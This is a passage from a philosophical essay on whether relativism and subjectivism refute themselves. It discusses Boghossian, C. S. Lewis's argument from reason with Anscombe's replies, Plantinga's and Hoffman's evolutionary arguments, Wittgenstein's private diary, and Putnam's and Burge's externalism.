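A strong relativist should reject step 3, which resembles the principle, valid in some systems of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. Perspectives might differ about what is true from other perspectives, just as they differ about everything else. Burnyeat's defence of Plato has the same weakness, since it treats something that is so in Socrates' world as a fact about Socrates' world. Mitchell, in *Is Global Truth-Relativism Self-Refuting?*, also concludes that Hales's charge rests on a faulty principle and that relativism about all truth does not refute itself.

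Relativism about everything is harder to keep consistent, however, once the relativist tries to state her own view. In *Thoroughly Relativistic Perspectives*, Ressler (2012) constructed five formal systems for such relativism, and all five allowed at least one thoroughly relativistic perspective. He then added an operator for saying what value a statement has in a perspective. A relativist needs some such operator to state her view. With it, only one system still allowed a thoroughly relativistic perspective, and that system used a "nonnormal" modal logic, which gives up some of the usual rules for necessity.

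Hales preferred to weaken the thesis. In his version, whatever is true is true from some perspective, just as whatever is true is possible. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Relativism and the Foundations of Philosophy*, which discusses his later book on the subject, points out that this allows some claims, or even all of them, to be absolutely true. It also requires the thesis itself to be absolutely true. A realist can therefore accept it. It leaves room for relative truths, but anyone who thinks a particular claim is only relatively true still has to argue that it is.

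### Boghossian, Galileo and Bellarmine

Paul Boghossian's *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) attacks relativism about all facts without assuming that the relativist must be speaking absolutely. Suppose a relativist says that there is no plain fact that it is raining, only the fact that it is raining *according to a theory we accept*. If it is a plain fact that we accept such a theory, then there are plain facts about people's beliefs, and it would be odd to allow those but none about rain. If it isn't a plain fact, the relativist must say that according to a theory we accept, there is a theory we accept, according to which it is raining. The same two options apply to this longer claim, and taking the second each time makes the claim grow without end. Nobody could think or understand an infinitely long claim, so this can't be what Anna means when she says that it is raining.

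The same argument works against Ben. He believes there are facts about thinkers, and when Clara thinks "Ben dislikes coriander", her thought seems to be true or false of Ben, whatever she or anyone else thinks about it.

Boghossian then considers a narrower relativism, about what counts as a good reason. In the early seventeenth century, Galileo used telescope observations to support the view that the Earth moves, and Cardinal Bellarmine appealed to Scripture against it. Richard Rorty doubted that we can call Bellarmine's standards irrational except by the standards that Galileo helped to establish. Each man could defend his standards only by using them, so it can seem that no fact settles whose were better.

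Boghossian replies that Bellarmine and Galileo had much the same basic standards. Bellarmine used his eyes to read the Bible and to see whether the sun was shining, and he drew ordinary inferences from what he saw. His belief that Scripture is a good guide to the heavens was a further belief, which he and Galileo could have discussed by standards they shared. This reply is persuasive about much of the dispute, but less so if Bellarmine gave Scripture an authority that no observation could reduce, because he would then have had at least one basic standard that Galileo lacked.

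Boghossian's more general argument starts from the relativist's claim that nothing is simply a good reason for anything, and that reasons are good only according to some system of standards. Such a system consists of general claims about what is a good reason for what. If every particular claim about what is a good reason for what is untrue, the general ones presumably are too. It is then hard to see why anyone should care what follows from them.

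Crispin Wright answered that a relativist doesn't have to call the ordinary claims untrue. She can keep their content and say that their truth varies with a standard, as relativists about taste do. This avoids Boghossian's argument, because no system then consists of untrue claims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* describes a view of this kind that John MacFarlane defends. He holds that the truth of "Galileo knows the earth revolves around the sun" depends on the standards in play where someone assesses the sentence. But a person can know only what is true, so Galileo knows this only if the Earth does revolve around the Sun. The standard may determine how good his evidence has to be, but not whether it does.

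### Which versions survive

Subjectivism about thought defeats itself if Ben offers it as true independently of thinkers. If he offers it only as a report of how things seem to him, he avoids contradiction, but Clara can accept the report and still believe the opposite. If he keeps adding qualifiers, as Protagoras might, he ends up with a claim that nobody can state in full. None of this proves that he is wrong to hold his outlook, but it does mean that he can't give anyone else a reason to share it without relying on a kind of correctness that it rules out.

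Hales's weaker thesis is consistent because it rules out so little. Moore's claim that all beliefs may be from some point of view is also consistent and considerably stronger, but a realist about rain could accept it. Relativism about taste doesn't refute itself, because someone who states it isn't making a claim about taste. Nor does relativism about how much evidence knowledge requires, because someone can state it without claiming to know anything. Anti-realism also avoids refuting itself, because its own thesis can be among the truths that somebody could in principle recognise.

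It is harder to tell whether Barnes and Bloor's 1982 claim refutes itself. Freedman reads them as saying that a community's consensus makes beliefs true or false. Suppose everyone in a village agrees that whether it is raining does not depend on their consensus. If consensus makes beliefs true, this belief is true in the village, so the villagers' consensus does not determine whether it is raining there. Barnes and Bloor could reply, as Protagoras would, that the belief is true only *for the village*. But most communities, including the one sociologists belong to, probably hold the same belief about the weather.

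## Whether beliefs with non-rational causes can be trusted

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, thought that if thinking were only an event in someone's mind, science would have no better claim to truth than taste has. In *Surprised by Joy* (1955), he recalls believing both that the universe revealed by the senses was the basic reality and that logical reasoning gave "indisputable truth". His friend Owen Barfield persuaded him that these beliefs were inconsistent. If thought were "a purely subjective event", Lewis wrote, people would have to stop claiming that it gave such truth. *Owen Barfield persuades Lewis to reject "realism"* (2023) reproduces the passage.

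Lewis thought he had to accept either a behaviourist theory of logic or the view that the whole universe is ultimately mental. He found the first impossible to believe, so he accepted the second. But there seem to be other options, since Frege rejected psychological accounts of logic without concluding that the universe is mental. Lewis's later versions of the argument are better because they start from what makes a belief worth trusting.

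### The argument from reason

In "De Futilitate", a wartime talk excerpted in *C.S. Lewis on Intentional Thoughts*, Lewis argues from the case of an astronomer and a distant star:

1. The astronomer's thoughts about the star can be true.
2. Her brain, considered as a lump of matter, has spatial, temporal and quantitative relations to the star, but it makes no sense to say that one lump of matter is true about another.
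3. So her thoughts are something more than her brain considered as a lump of matter.

Lewis's argument depends heavily on the words "considered as a lump of matter". A map of Oxford, considered as a sheet of paper, has a weight and a size but is neither accurate nor inaccurate, and this doesn't show that the map contains anything besides paper and ink. Lewis could answer that a map is accurate only because people use it as a map, whereas nobody reads the astronomer's brain. That reply is fair, and his opponent would then have to explain how a brain state comes to be about a star.

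His best-known argument is about inference. Lewis (1947), in *Miracles*, defines naturalism as the view that nothing exists except nature, a single system in which every event happens because of other events. He asks us to compare two men who think that a dog is dangerous. The first has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. The second is afraid of all black dogs because one bit him as a child. Both explanations give the cause of a belief, but only the second discredits it. Lewis's reasoning from there goes roughly like this:

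1. If naturalism is true, earlier events in nature fully explain every thought.
2. These events are irrational causes.
3. No thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it.
4. So if naturalism is true, no thought is valid.
5. Naturalists reach naturalism by thinking.
6. So if naturalism is true, the thinking that leads people to it is worthless.

This doesn't show that naturalism is false, since a view can be true even if nobody could have a good reason to hold it. To show that it is false, Lewis has to add that some of our thoughts are valid, which his opponents will hardly deny.

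Lewis expected naturalists to say that natural selection has weeded out people with less accurate thoughts. He answered that we know about natural selection only by inference, so nobody can use it to prove that inference is valid. *The Light From Behind the Sun*, a collection of his statements of the argument, includes a comparison with a man who warns a newcomer not to trust anyone in the office, yet expects the newcomer to trust him. But a naturalist only has to show that inference could work if naturalism were true, not prove from nothing that it does work. She can use inference to show this, just as Lewis uses it in his own argument. Nagel's point that nobody can criticise reason without using it doesn't settle where reason came from either.

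### Anscombe's criticisms

On 2 February 1948, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe read a reply to Lewis's chapter at the Socratic Club in Oxford. She was a Catholic in her twenties who also thought that naturalism was untenable. *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011) sets out her criticisms and how Lewis responded.

She objected first to the word "irrational". A childhood fear is an irrational cause of belief, but most natural causes are merely *non-rational*, neither reasonable nor unreasonable. We distrust the man who fears black dogs because we know that fears like his often produce false beliefs. *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* (2013), which otherwise examines her reply critically, concedes that even if some non-rational causes mislead people, it doesn't follow that all of them do. The light that enters Anna's eye from a wet street is no more rational than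 delirium, but the beliefs it produces about streets are usually true. So step 3 of the argument is false if "irrational" covers everything that isn't itself reasoning.

Anscombe next objected to Lewis's use of the word "valid". We already use this word to distinguish good reasoning from bad, as when we say that Anna's inference from the wet window to rain was invalid. If someone grants that an argument is good in this sense and then asks whether it is *really* valid, it isn't clear what he is asking. In a phrase that Smilde quotes, Anscombe asked whether Lewis's question was about "the validity of *valid* reasoning". Lewis conceded that he had chosen a bad word, and said that "veridical", meaning truth-telling, would have been better. This answers her complaint about the word but leaves his question open, because people can know which arguments they call good and still wonder whether such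 reasoning leads them to the truth about distant stars.

Her third criticism was that a causal explanation need not compete with a reason. Someone who asks Anna "Why do you believe that?" may want her grounds or the history of her brain, and a complete answer to one question need not mention the other. A neurologist who traces every signal from her eye to her lips hasn't shown whether she had grounds for saying that the street was wet. To find out whether her grounds are good, we examine the argument. On Smilde's reading, Anscombe held that there is no such thing as a cause of rationality, so it makes no sense to look for one outside nature.

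This defeats the argument as Lewis first stated it, but doesn't answer a question he went on to ask. If the neurologist's account is complete, would Anna have said the same thing even without grounds?

### What Lewis changed in 1960

Lewis replaced more than half of the chapter for the 1960 edition of *Miracles*, called it *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, and now distinguished two senses of "because". In "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday", the word introduces a cause. In "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet", it introduces a ground for believing he is ill, although staying in bed didn't make him ill.

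Every belief is an event, so a naturalist has to say it has a cause. The belief also has to follow from good grounds, or it will be true only by luck. But people fail to draw most of the conclusions that follow from what they think, so a ground can't produce a belief merely by being a ground. Lewis concluded that one thought can cause another "by being *seen to be*" a ground for it. According to Leadership University's *Lewis on Naturalism*, the core of the new argument is that if having good grounds makes no causal difference to what people infer, their inferences are not in general reasonable. Lewis thought that naturalism rules out such a difference.

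This is a much better argument because it no longer depends on comparing every natural cause to madness. It explains what would be wrong with a mind whose conclusions always had causes unconnected with their grounds, even if those conclusions happened to be right.

Lewis also wrote that an act of knowing must be "determined, in a sense, solely by what is known". He compared it to hearing, where a ringing in the ears does not count if a cold fully explains it, and real hearing is what remains after we discount the ringing. *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013) extends the comparison by likening a naturalist to someone who claims to have heard that everything we hear is tinnitus. But the comparison also helps the naturalist. When Anna hears a bell, the bell shakes the air, the air moves her eardrum and a nerve fires. This is a full causal explanation, and she hears the bell *because* the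 explanation begins with it. Tinnitus fails to count as hearing because no outside sound causes it, not because it has a full causal explanation.

The comparison works less well for axioms, since the fact that things equal to the same thing are equal to one another doesn't act on our senses as a sound does. Lewis said that we simply see that it must be so, but this leaves the same difficulty Frege had in explaining how anyone grasps a timeless thought. Seeing that one thing follows from another raises a further problem. In 1895, Lewis Carroll imagined a tortoise who accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows. The tortoise then asks for another such premise, and so on forever. At some point a thinker has to draw a conclusion without first judging that it follows. So perhaps seeing that a conclusion follows is partly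 the ability to make good inferences and avoid bad ones.

In 1981, Anscombe commented that the new version was an improvement and showed that Lewis recognised how deep the problem was. But Smilde reports that she complained that he never explored the idea of an act of knowing determined solely by what is known, "which is obviously crucial". She also thought nobody had yet answered his question about how the grounds for a belief are connected with its actual occurrence.

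### An adding machine

An old shop's adding machine has keys, gears and numbered wheels. When someone enters 7 and 5 and pulls the handle, the wheels turn to 12. A mechanic can explain every movement by the shapes of the gears and the force on the handle without mentioning arithmetic, but the answer is still correct and will be correct the next time too.

This answer is not worthless, and shopkeepers rightly relied on such machines, so step 3 of the 1947 argument does not apply to answers in general. Now suppose that a gear loses a tooth and the wheels show 11. The mechanic can explain this answer just as completely as the other. The difference is whether the gears are arranged so that the final position of the wheels matches the sum of the numbers entered. A process can be entirely mechanical and still be sensitive to the right answer, in the sense that different numbers would have led to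 a different result.

Lewis could reply that people who understood addition designed the machine. He objected only to reason coming from something that doesn't reason. But the gears work the same way whatever made them. If lightning fused scrap metal into an exact copy, the copy would add equally well. Still, nobody who knew that lightning had made it would trust it before checking, so the reply raises a good question about why anyone should expect a process without a designer to produce reliable thinkers.

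The machine also doesn't believe that 7 and 5 make 12, or know that it is adding. Its wheels stand for numbers because people painted numerals on them and use them that way. If someone painted the numerals in a different order, the same movements would give wrong answers. So the example shows that something can have a complete physical cause and still be reliably correct. It doesn't explain how anything could mean 12 without a person to read it, or how producing a conclusion differs from understanding why it follows.

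### Reasons as causes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson offered an answer to the question Anscombe said was still open. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), he argued that a person's reasons are among the causes of what she does. His main argument is that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without performing it *for* that reason. When she does act for that reason, we say she acted because of it, and Davidson thought this "because" was best understood as causal.

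The same distinction applies to beliefs. Suppose Anna's brother believes it will rain. He has seen black clouds coming and has also read a horoscope predicting a wet day. If he would have ignored the clouds without the horoscope, his belief isn't based on his good evidence, even though he has it. A person believes something for a reason only if he has that reason and it helps produce or sustain the belief.

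This is close to what Lewis wanted in 1960, but Davidson thought it was compatible with every event having a physical cause. In *Mental Events* (1970), he argued that each mental event is also a physical event that we can describe in another way. Anna's seeing the clouds might be a pattern of activity in her brain. When the neurologist says that this activity caused a later pattern, and her husband says that seeing the clouds led her to expect rain, they are talking about the same two events. The philosopher David Kyle Johnson has made a similar reply to Lewis. According to Pints with Jack (2023), he thinks that if mental events are brain events, reasons can be the ultimate explanations of thoughts even if naturalism is true.

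A reason has to cause a belief in the right way. Davidson makes the same point about action with the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that he lets go. His wish and his belief caused his hand to open, but he didn't let go for that reason. Likewise, Anna might learn that the roads are icy, panic, and become certain that her husband has crashed. The ice is some evidence of a crash, but the panic would have made her just as certain on much worse evidence. Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right way is.

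Critics have also asked whether the *content* of a reason has any effect on his view. If the brain event has all of its effects because of its electrical and chemical properties, the fact that it is a thought about clouds may make no more difference than the meaning of a singer's words does when a high note breaks a glass. A naturalist can answer that Anna would not have taken her umbrella if she had thought the sky was clear. But this answer assumes that a brain state with a different content would also have had different physical effects. Alvin Plantinga's argument is mainly about whether evolution gives us any reason to expect that.

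### Plantinga's probabilities

Plantinga, an American philosopher of religion, developed his argument from the early 1990s on. According to *The Self-Defeat of Naturalism*, his target is narrower than Lewis's, because he does not argue against naturalism on its own. Let N be naturalism, E the claim that our minds evolved by the processes that biologists describe, and R the claim that our ways of forming beliefs are reliable. He argues:

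1. The probability of R, given N and E, is low, or else nobody can say what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts N and E and sees this has a reason to give up R.
3. Anyone who has a reason to give up R has a reason to give up every belief that depends on R, including the belief in N and E.
4. So nobody who sees this can rationally accept both N and E.

Premise 1 is based on the fact that natural selection acts on behaviour. Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man, Paul, who sees a tiger. Paul needs to run away, but he doesn't need a true belief about why. Perhaps he would love to be eaten by a tiger, thinks this one is unlikely to eat him, and runs off to look for one that is more likely to. His false belief and odd desire together make him run away, as he needs to.

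The more serious possibility is that the content of beliefs makes no difference to behaviour at all. Plantinga thinks that any particular belief would then be about as likely to be false as true. Suppose someone has 1,000 independent beliefs, each with a probability of one half of being true, and that a reliable thinker needs at least three quarters of them to be true. In *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011), he gives the probability that this person is reliable as less than 10⁻⁵⁸. The arithmetic is right, since this is the same as the probability of getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin.

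The tiny figure comes from assuming that beliefs are independent, like 1,000 separate tosses. But people's beliefs often depend on the same thing. If Anna's eyes work well, most of her beliefs about the street will be true, and if they work badly, many will be false. In the extreme case in which all 1,000 beliefs are true or all are false, the probability that at least 750 are true is one half. Plantinga could accept this and still say that one half is too low for comfort.

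The figure also covers only some of the possibilities. If C is the claim that the content of beliefs affects behaviour, then:

P(R | N and E) = P(R | N, E and C) × P(C | N and E) + P(R | N, E and not-C) × P(not-C | N and E)

Suppose a naturalist gives R a probability of 0.9 if content affects behaviour (C), and gives C a probability of 0.95. The overall probability of R is then more than 0.85, even if R has no chance without C. Someone who gives C a probability of 0.1 will get a low result. So the argument depends on whether a naturalist has good reason to think that content matters, and the calculation about 1,000 beliefs doesn't help to decide that.

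One of Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober's objections in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism* (1998) is about Paul. Selection can act only on variants that occur in a population. A zebra might be safer with a machine gun than it is running away, but selection could not favour the gun because no zebra was ever born with one. Likewise, we can invent strange beliefs and desires that would save Paul, but Plantinga needs some reason to think that creatures with them existed. Such creatures would also need a different strange belief for every danger, whereas a man who fears tigers and can recognise them is ready for the next tiger he meets.

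Fitelson and Sober also doubt premise 2. A claim can be improbable given one thing a person believes and still be well supported by everything she knows. Given only that Anna has neighbours, it is improbable that one of them is spraying her window with a hose, but she has seen him do it. Plantinga can answer that all the naturalist's other evidence comes from the faculties that are in doubt. He compares the naturalist to a visitor to a factory who sees red widgets and then learns that a red light is shining on them. The visitor can no longer use the widgets' red appearance as evidence that they are red.

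The comparison is fair only if premise 1 gives the naturalist as much reason for doubt as the lamp gives the visitor. The visitor has a specific reason to expect that the widgets would look red whatever their colour, but premise 1 gives the naturalist no such reason to expect that the street would look wet whether or not it was.

Fitelson and Sober also object that even if Plantinga's argument showed that we can't assume most of our beliefs are true, it wouldn't follow that we should give up belief in evolution. That belief might be one of the true ones, and people have particular evidence for it. To reach his conclusion, Plantinga would have to cast doubt even on the claim that a fair number of our beliefs are true. Selection may well have made people poor judges of tiny particles and distant galaxies, for example, without making them poor judges of what a measuring instrument reads.

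### Whether fitness beats truth

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, thinks that evolution has given people false perceptions of almost everything. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where a blue, rectangular icon helps people use a file that is neither blue nor rectangular. Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues try to prove in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) that selection favours this kind of perception.

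Their model has a set of world states, each with a payoff that measures how much it helps an organism to survive and reproduce. Organisms receive signals from the world, and a signal can come from more than one state. Two strategies compete:

- *Truth* uses each signal to estimate which world state is most likely, and then chooses the option whose estimated state has the higher payoff.
- *Fitness-only* ignores which state the world is in and chooses the signal with the higher average payoff.

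Suppose an animal must choose between a red patch and a green one. The red patch has a 60% chance of holding berries worth 5 and otherwise holds nothing. The green patch has a 60% chance of holding roots worth 4 and a 40% chance of holding honey worth 9. An animal using the Truth strategy guesses that the red patch holds berries and the green one holds roots, so it chooses red. But red patches are worth 3 on average (0.6 × 5) and green ones are worth 6 (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9), so an animal using the Fitness-only strategy chooses green and does better.

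The theorem considers every possible way of assigning payoffs and prior probabilities to world states. If there are *n* different signals, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

(*n* − 3) / (*n* − 1).

This is 0.8 with 11 signals and 0.98 with 101, and it approaches 1 as the number of signals grows. In the model, Truth would then usually die out.

Truth does so badly in the example because it acts on a guess without allowing for the chance that the guess is wrong. An animal that kept track of all the probabilities could represent the world accurately, work out that green patches are worth more on average, and do exactly as well as Fitness-only. So the theorem shows only that selection works against one way of using accurate information. The theorem also counts all possible assignments of payoffs, including those in which similar states have wildly different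 values. Real animals may face payoffs that depend on the world in more orderly ways.

Manolo Martínez raises a different objection in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019). He argues that Hoffman's reasoning applies to animals that respond to one simple cue. But an animal that has to combine information that reaches it in different ways may need to represent how things are before it can work out what would be useful. For a traveller choosing between two wells, a sign that ranks them is enough only if nothing else matters to her choice. If she also has to consider how thirsty she is and how much water she already has, she needs to know how much water each well contains.

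Goals change as well. Marlene Berke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that a person may want a stick for a fire one day and for self-defence the next. The stick doesn't look completely different when the goal changes, so the same perception has to serve both purposes. An animal that saw only how well things burn couldn't tell a heavy club from a light one that burned equally well. In their evolutionary simulations, where perception stayed fixed, increasing the number of independent goals reduced the difference between perceiving usefulness and perceiving the world accurately.

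These models show that Hoffman's result depends on assumptions that don't follow from selection alone. But they don't prove that human perception is accurate. They test whether creatures come to represent features built into a simulated world, so they can't show that the real world has the features people seem to see.

Even if Hoffman were right, it would not follow that thought is purely subjective. He claims that our perceptions misrepresent a reality that doesn't depend on us, and the animals in his argument starve if they choose badly, even if they are satisfied with their choice.

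Hoffman's conclusion also threatens the evidence for one of his premises. People learned about evolution by looking at fossils, finches and, later, the output of laboratory instruments. If perception misrepresents objects in space and time, it presumably misrepresents those too. Hoffman replies that he needs only the abstract mathematics of variation and selection, and that his argument applies to perception, not to logic or mathematics. This protects the theorem, whose truth doesn't depend on observation, but people would still need observation to discover that human perception arose by a process that fits the theorem.

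Hoffman could instead argue by reduction to absurdity. If perception is accurate, then evolution happened as biologists say. If evolution happened that way, then perception is not accurate. So perception is not accurate. This argument form is valid and doesn't refute itself, but Martínez and Berke and colleagues dispute its second step. Someone who accepts the conclusion also loses the biological explanation of why perception misleads us, much as Frege's physiologist lost his grounds for believing in his own nerves.

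## Whether the content of thought depends on the outside world

A perception can't misrepresent the world unless it represents the world as being some way, so even Hoffman's argument assumes that perceptions have content. Subjectivists assume something similar about thoughts. When Ben calls Anna's belief about the rain a mere fact about Anna, he takes it for granted that she has a belief with a definite content, and that it would have that content whatever lay outside her. Some philosophers deny this. Their objection goes:

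1. A thought must have a content, such as that it is raining. Otherwise it is only a sensation, or some activity in a brain.
2. Nothing inside a thinker can give a thought its content without help from outside.
3. So a thought with no connection to anything outside its thinker would have no content.
4. So a subjectivist who cuts thoughts off from the world has nothing left to call subjective.

Ben can't answer this objection by adding "for me" to everything he says, because the objection is that he would not be saying anything. But step 2 is a bold claim. It seems least plausible for thoughts about the thinker's own sensations, and the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein chose to test it on those thoughts.

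### A diary of one sensation

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary about a certain sensation by writing "S" in a calendar on every day he has it. Nobody else could understand this sign, because it refers to something only he can know. By contrast, other people can usually tell whether a child has learned the word "toothache", because children in pain cry and adults teach them words to use in place of crying.

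The diarist can't define "S" in other words. He can only concentrate on the sensation as he writes the sign, to try to fix the connection between them in his mind. Wittgenstein replies that the diarist succeeds only if he later remembers the connection correctly, and that nothing in this case distinguishes remembering it correctly from seeming to. "Whatever is going to seem right to me is right", Wittgenstein writes, so it makes no sense to speak of "right" here.

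The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* argues that the question is whether the diarist ever had anything to remember. Many readers have instead taken the point to be that his memory might fail, which would be a weak argument, since people also forget what public words mean. Suppose the diarist writes "S" again a week later. If he means "the kind of sensation I have now", he can't be wrong, but he is only defining the sign again, not reporting anything. If he means "the kind I named last week", he must already have named a kind. Any sensation resembles many others in some way, and neither concentrating on it nor his present impression that he settled the matter can determine which resemblances count. Wittgenstein compares relying on such an impression to buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that its news is true.

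He also considers a diarist who discovers that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S". The sign is now useful because he can report a rise in his blood pressure without an instrument. But other people can check his reports against a gauge, so they can learn what "S" means too.

If Protagoras's doctrine covers all judgement, every word becomes like "S". Anna might have learned "cold" from her parents and still be the measure of what is cold for her. But she would also be the measure of whether she uses the word today as she did yesterday, so nothing could count as using it wrongly.

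Critics of Wittgenstein objected that a person isolated from birth could invent a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts this, because such a person would live in a world that doesn't depend on his impressions. He might scratch a mark on trees with poisonous fruit, and fall ill when he made a mistake. On this reading, thought needs something independent of the thinker, but not necessarily other people.

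Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, proposed a different reading of Wittgenstein in 1982. All the sums Anna has done fit the rule for addition, but they also fit strange rules that give different answers only for sums she has never tried. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about Anna alone makes it true that she means addition by "plus", and that we can say she does only because her community accepts how she uses the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this is a misreading, because Wittgenstein raises the puzzle only to say that it rests on a misunderstanding.

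Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, thinks the diary argument cannot be cogent. One might say, for example, that an itch simply *is* more like other itches than like a toothache, and that this is enough to give "S" a meaning even if nobody can check it. That reply seems reasonable, but it doesn't help Ben, because it makes the diarist right or wrong according to whether two sensations really are alike, whatever he thinks.

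### Twin Earth

Content externalism is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history. Its best-known defence starts with the meaning of words. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a planet called Twin Earth, where a different liquid fills the lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst. It has a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. People there speak English and call this liquid "water". The story is set in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could tell XYZ from H2O. Oscar lives on Earth and has a double on Twin Earth.

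- What stays the same: how the two men look and feel, what they say to themselves, and what they believe about the liquid they call "water".
- What changes: the liquid around them.

Putnam concludes that Oscar's word "water" applied to H2O, and his double's to XYZ, long before anyone knew the difference. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that anything else is water if it is the same liquid as this. Finding out whether something is the same liquid may take a great deal of research. If someone had brought Oscar a bucket of XYZ in 1750, he would have called it water and been wrong, although nobody at the time could have shown that he was wrong.

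In 1750, "water" may have applied to any liquid that looked and tasted right, and chemists may have narrowed its meaning later. The example also has a technical problem, since human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar's double can't be an exact copy of him.

Putnam's example of two trees avoids both difficulties. He says that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. But when he says "elm" he refers to elms, because he belongs to a community in which some people can tell them apart. Suppose that people on Twin Earth have swapped the two words. Putnam's double there could be identical to him, molecule for molecule, and still mean beeches by "elm".

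### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, applies this kind of reasoning to beliefs. His example has three steps:

1. A patient has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis affects only joints. The patient gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong.
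2. Imagine that the patient has the same life up to the moment he speaks to the doctor, but in a community where people also use "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints. His body, his pains and the words he has heard and spoken are the same. Only the way other people use the word is different.
3. In that community "arthritis" does not mean arthritis. So the patient there never believed that he had arthritis in his thigh. He believed something else.

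The patient's belief is false in the first community, but his counterpart's belief may well be true, although nothing inside them differs.

An opponent could say that the patient only misunderstood a word and had the same belief in both communities. This would be plausible if he thought arthritis was a kind of fruit, but he has many true beliefs about arthritis and accepts the doctor's correction as news about his illness. If he had been using a private notion, he could have answered that the doctor was talking about something else.

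In Burge's example, the community helps to determine what the patient believes but not whether he is right, so the example gives Barnes and Bloor less support than it might seem to. Once we know that his belief is about arthritis, we have to look at his thigh to find out whether it is true. Wittgenstein makes a similar distinction when asked whether human agreement decides what is true. He answers that people agree in the language they use, but it is what they *say* in that language that is true or false.

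### Brains in a vat

*Brains in a Vat* introduces Putnam's theory of reference with the case of an ant on a beach that happens to trace a line resembling a drawing of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn him, however good the likeness. Putnam thought that words and mental images, too, refer to things only if they are suitably connected to them. He argued that nobody can refer to trees without some causal contact with trees or with things they could use to describe trees.

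Now suppose a brain has spent its whole existence in a vat, where a machine that came about by chance gives it all of Anna's experiences. The brain has never had contact with trees, brains or vats. If its word "vat" refers to anything, it might refer to a feature of the machine's program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* gives a short version of Putnam's argument, which Anna can use herself:

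1. If I have always been a brain in a vat, my word "brain" does not refer to brains.
2. My word "brain" refers to brains.
3. So I have not always been a brain in a vat.

Critics ask how Anna can know premise 2. If she might be a brain in a vat, she might also be speaking the brain's language, in which "brain" refers to something in the program. Putnam's defenders answer that she can truly say "my word 'brain' refers to brains" in whichever language she speaks. They are right, but their answer casts doubt on premise 1. If the sentence is true in any language she might speak, she should apparently also accept "if I am a brain in a vat, my word 'brain' refers to brains".

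Gary Ebbs avoids this problem by allowing Anna to use what she already knows. She needed ordinary knowledge about brains and machines even to state the hypothesis, and she can use the same knowledge to support both premises. This seems the best version of the argument, although it offers nothing to someone who has already given up all such knowledge. *Brains in a Vat* also objects that Putnam's theory, together with other assumptions in his argument, implies that we cannot know what we mean or think.

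The argument also fails for a brain recently moved into a vat, because Premise 1 does not cover that case. Suppose surgeons did this to Anna last night without telling her. She had spent years among trees and brains, so her words keep their meanings, at least for a while. When she thinks this morning that she has hands, her thought is about hands, and it is false.

Some philosophers, including Putnam, would rule this out by appealing to what surgeons can currently do. David Christensen thinks the recent case is as much of a problem as the lifelong one. Thorpe, in *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument*, argues that the recent case is inadequate for the sceptic's purposes. Whoever is right about scepticism, the recent case shows that a belief can get its content from the world and still be wrong about it.

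Thomas Nagel replied to Putnam differently. He says that if a brain in a vat can't think that it is one, he should instead express his doubt by saying that perhaps he can't even think the truth about what he is, because he lacks the concepts. Someone could object that we have no idea what such concepts would be. Learning Danish gives us new concepts, but Danish speakers live in the same world as we do, and nothing they teach us makes all our old thoughts look unreliable. Thorpe and Crispin Wright reply that Nagel needs only logic and the idea of a thinker to describe his predicament. If so, externalism about content is compatible with the realist's view that there may be truths we can't think at all.

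### Davidson's interpreter

Donald Davidson argued that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false. He asked how an interpreter with no dictionary could understand a stranger's language. Suppose the stranger says "plim" when rain begins and denies it in sunshine. What she says depends on both what her words mean and what she believes, and at first the interpreter knows neither. The interpreter can start only by assuming that she is usually right about what is in front of her, in which case "plim" probably means that it is raining.

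A rival could claim that "plim" means that the sun is shining and that the stranger is wrong every time. But he could assign her any beliefs he liked in the same way, and nothing she did could count for or against his choice. Davidson also thought that a mistake needs a background of true beliefs. Anna can wrongly believe that rain wet her window because she knows a good deal about rain and windows. If nearly everything she believed about rain were false, it would be hard to say why her mistake was about rain.

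So far, this shows only that the interpreter must find the stranger mostly right by *his* standards. Perhaps both of them are wrong, as ancient astronomers were about the Earth. Davidson tried to close this gap in the 1970s and 1980s by imagining an omniscient interpreter:

1. An omniscient interpreter would have to use the same method, so he would find Anna mostly right by his own standards.
2. His standards are correct, because he knows everything about the world.
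3. So Anna is mostly right.

Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in 1985 that premises 1 and 2 describe only what would be true *if* there were such an interpreter. A world in which an omniscient being interprets Anna may differ from ours in other ways, including how reliable she is. Unless an omniscient interpreter actually exists, nothing follows about the actual Anna. The alleged mistake resembles the conditional fallacy in Putnam's definition of truth.

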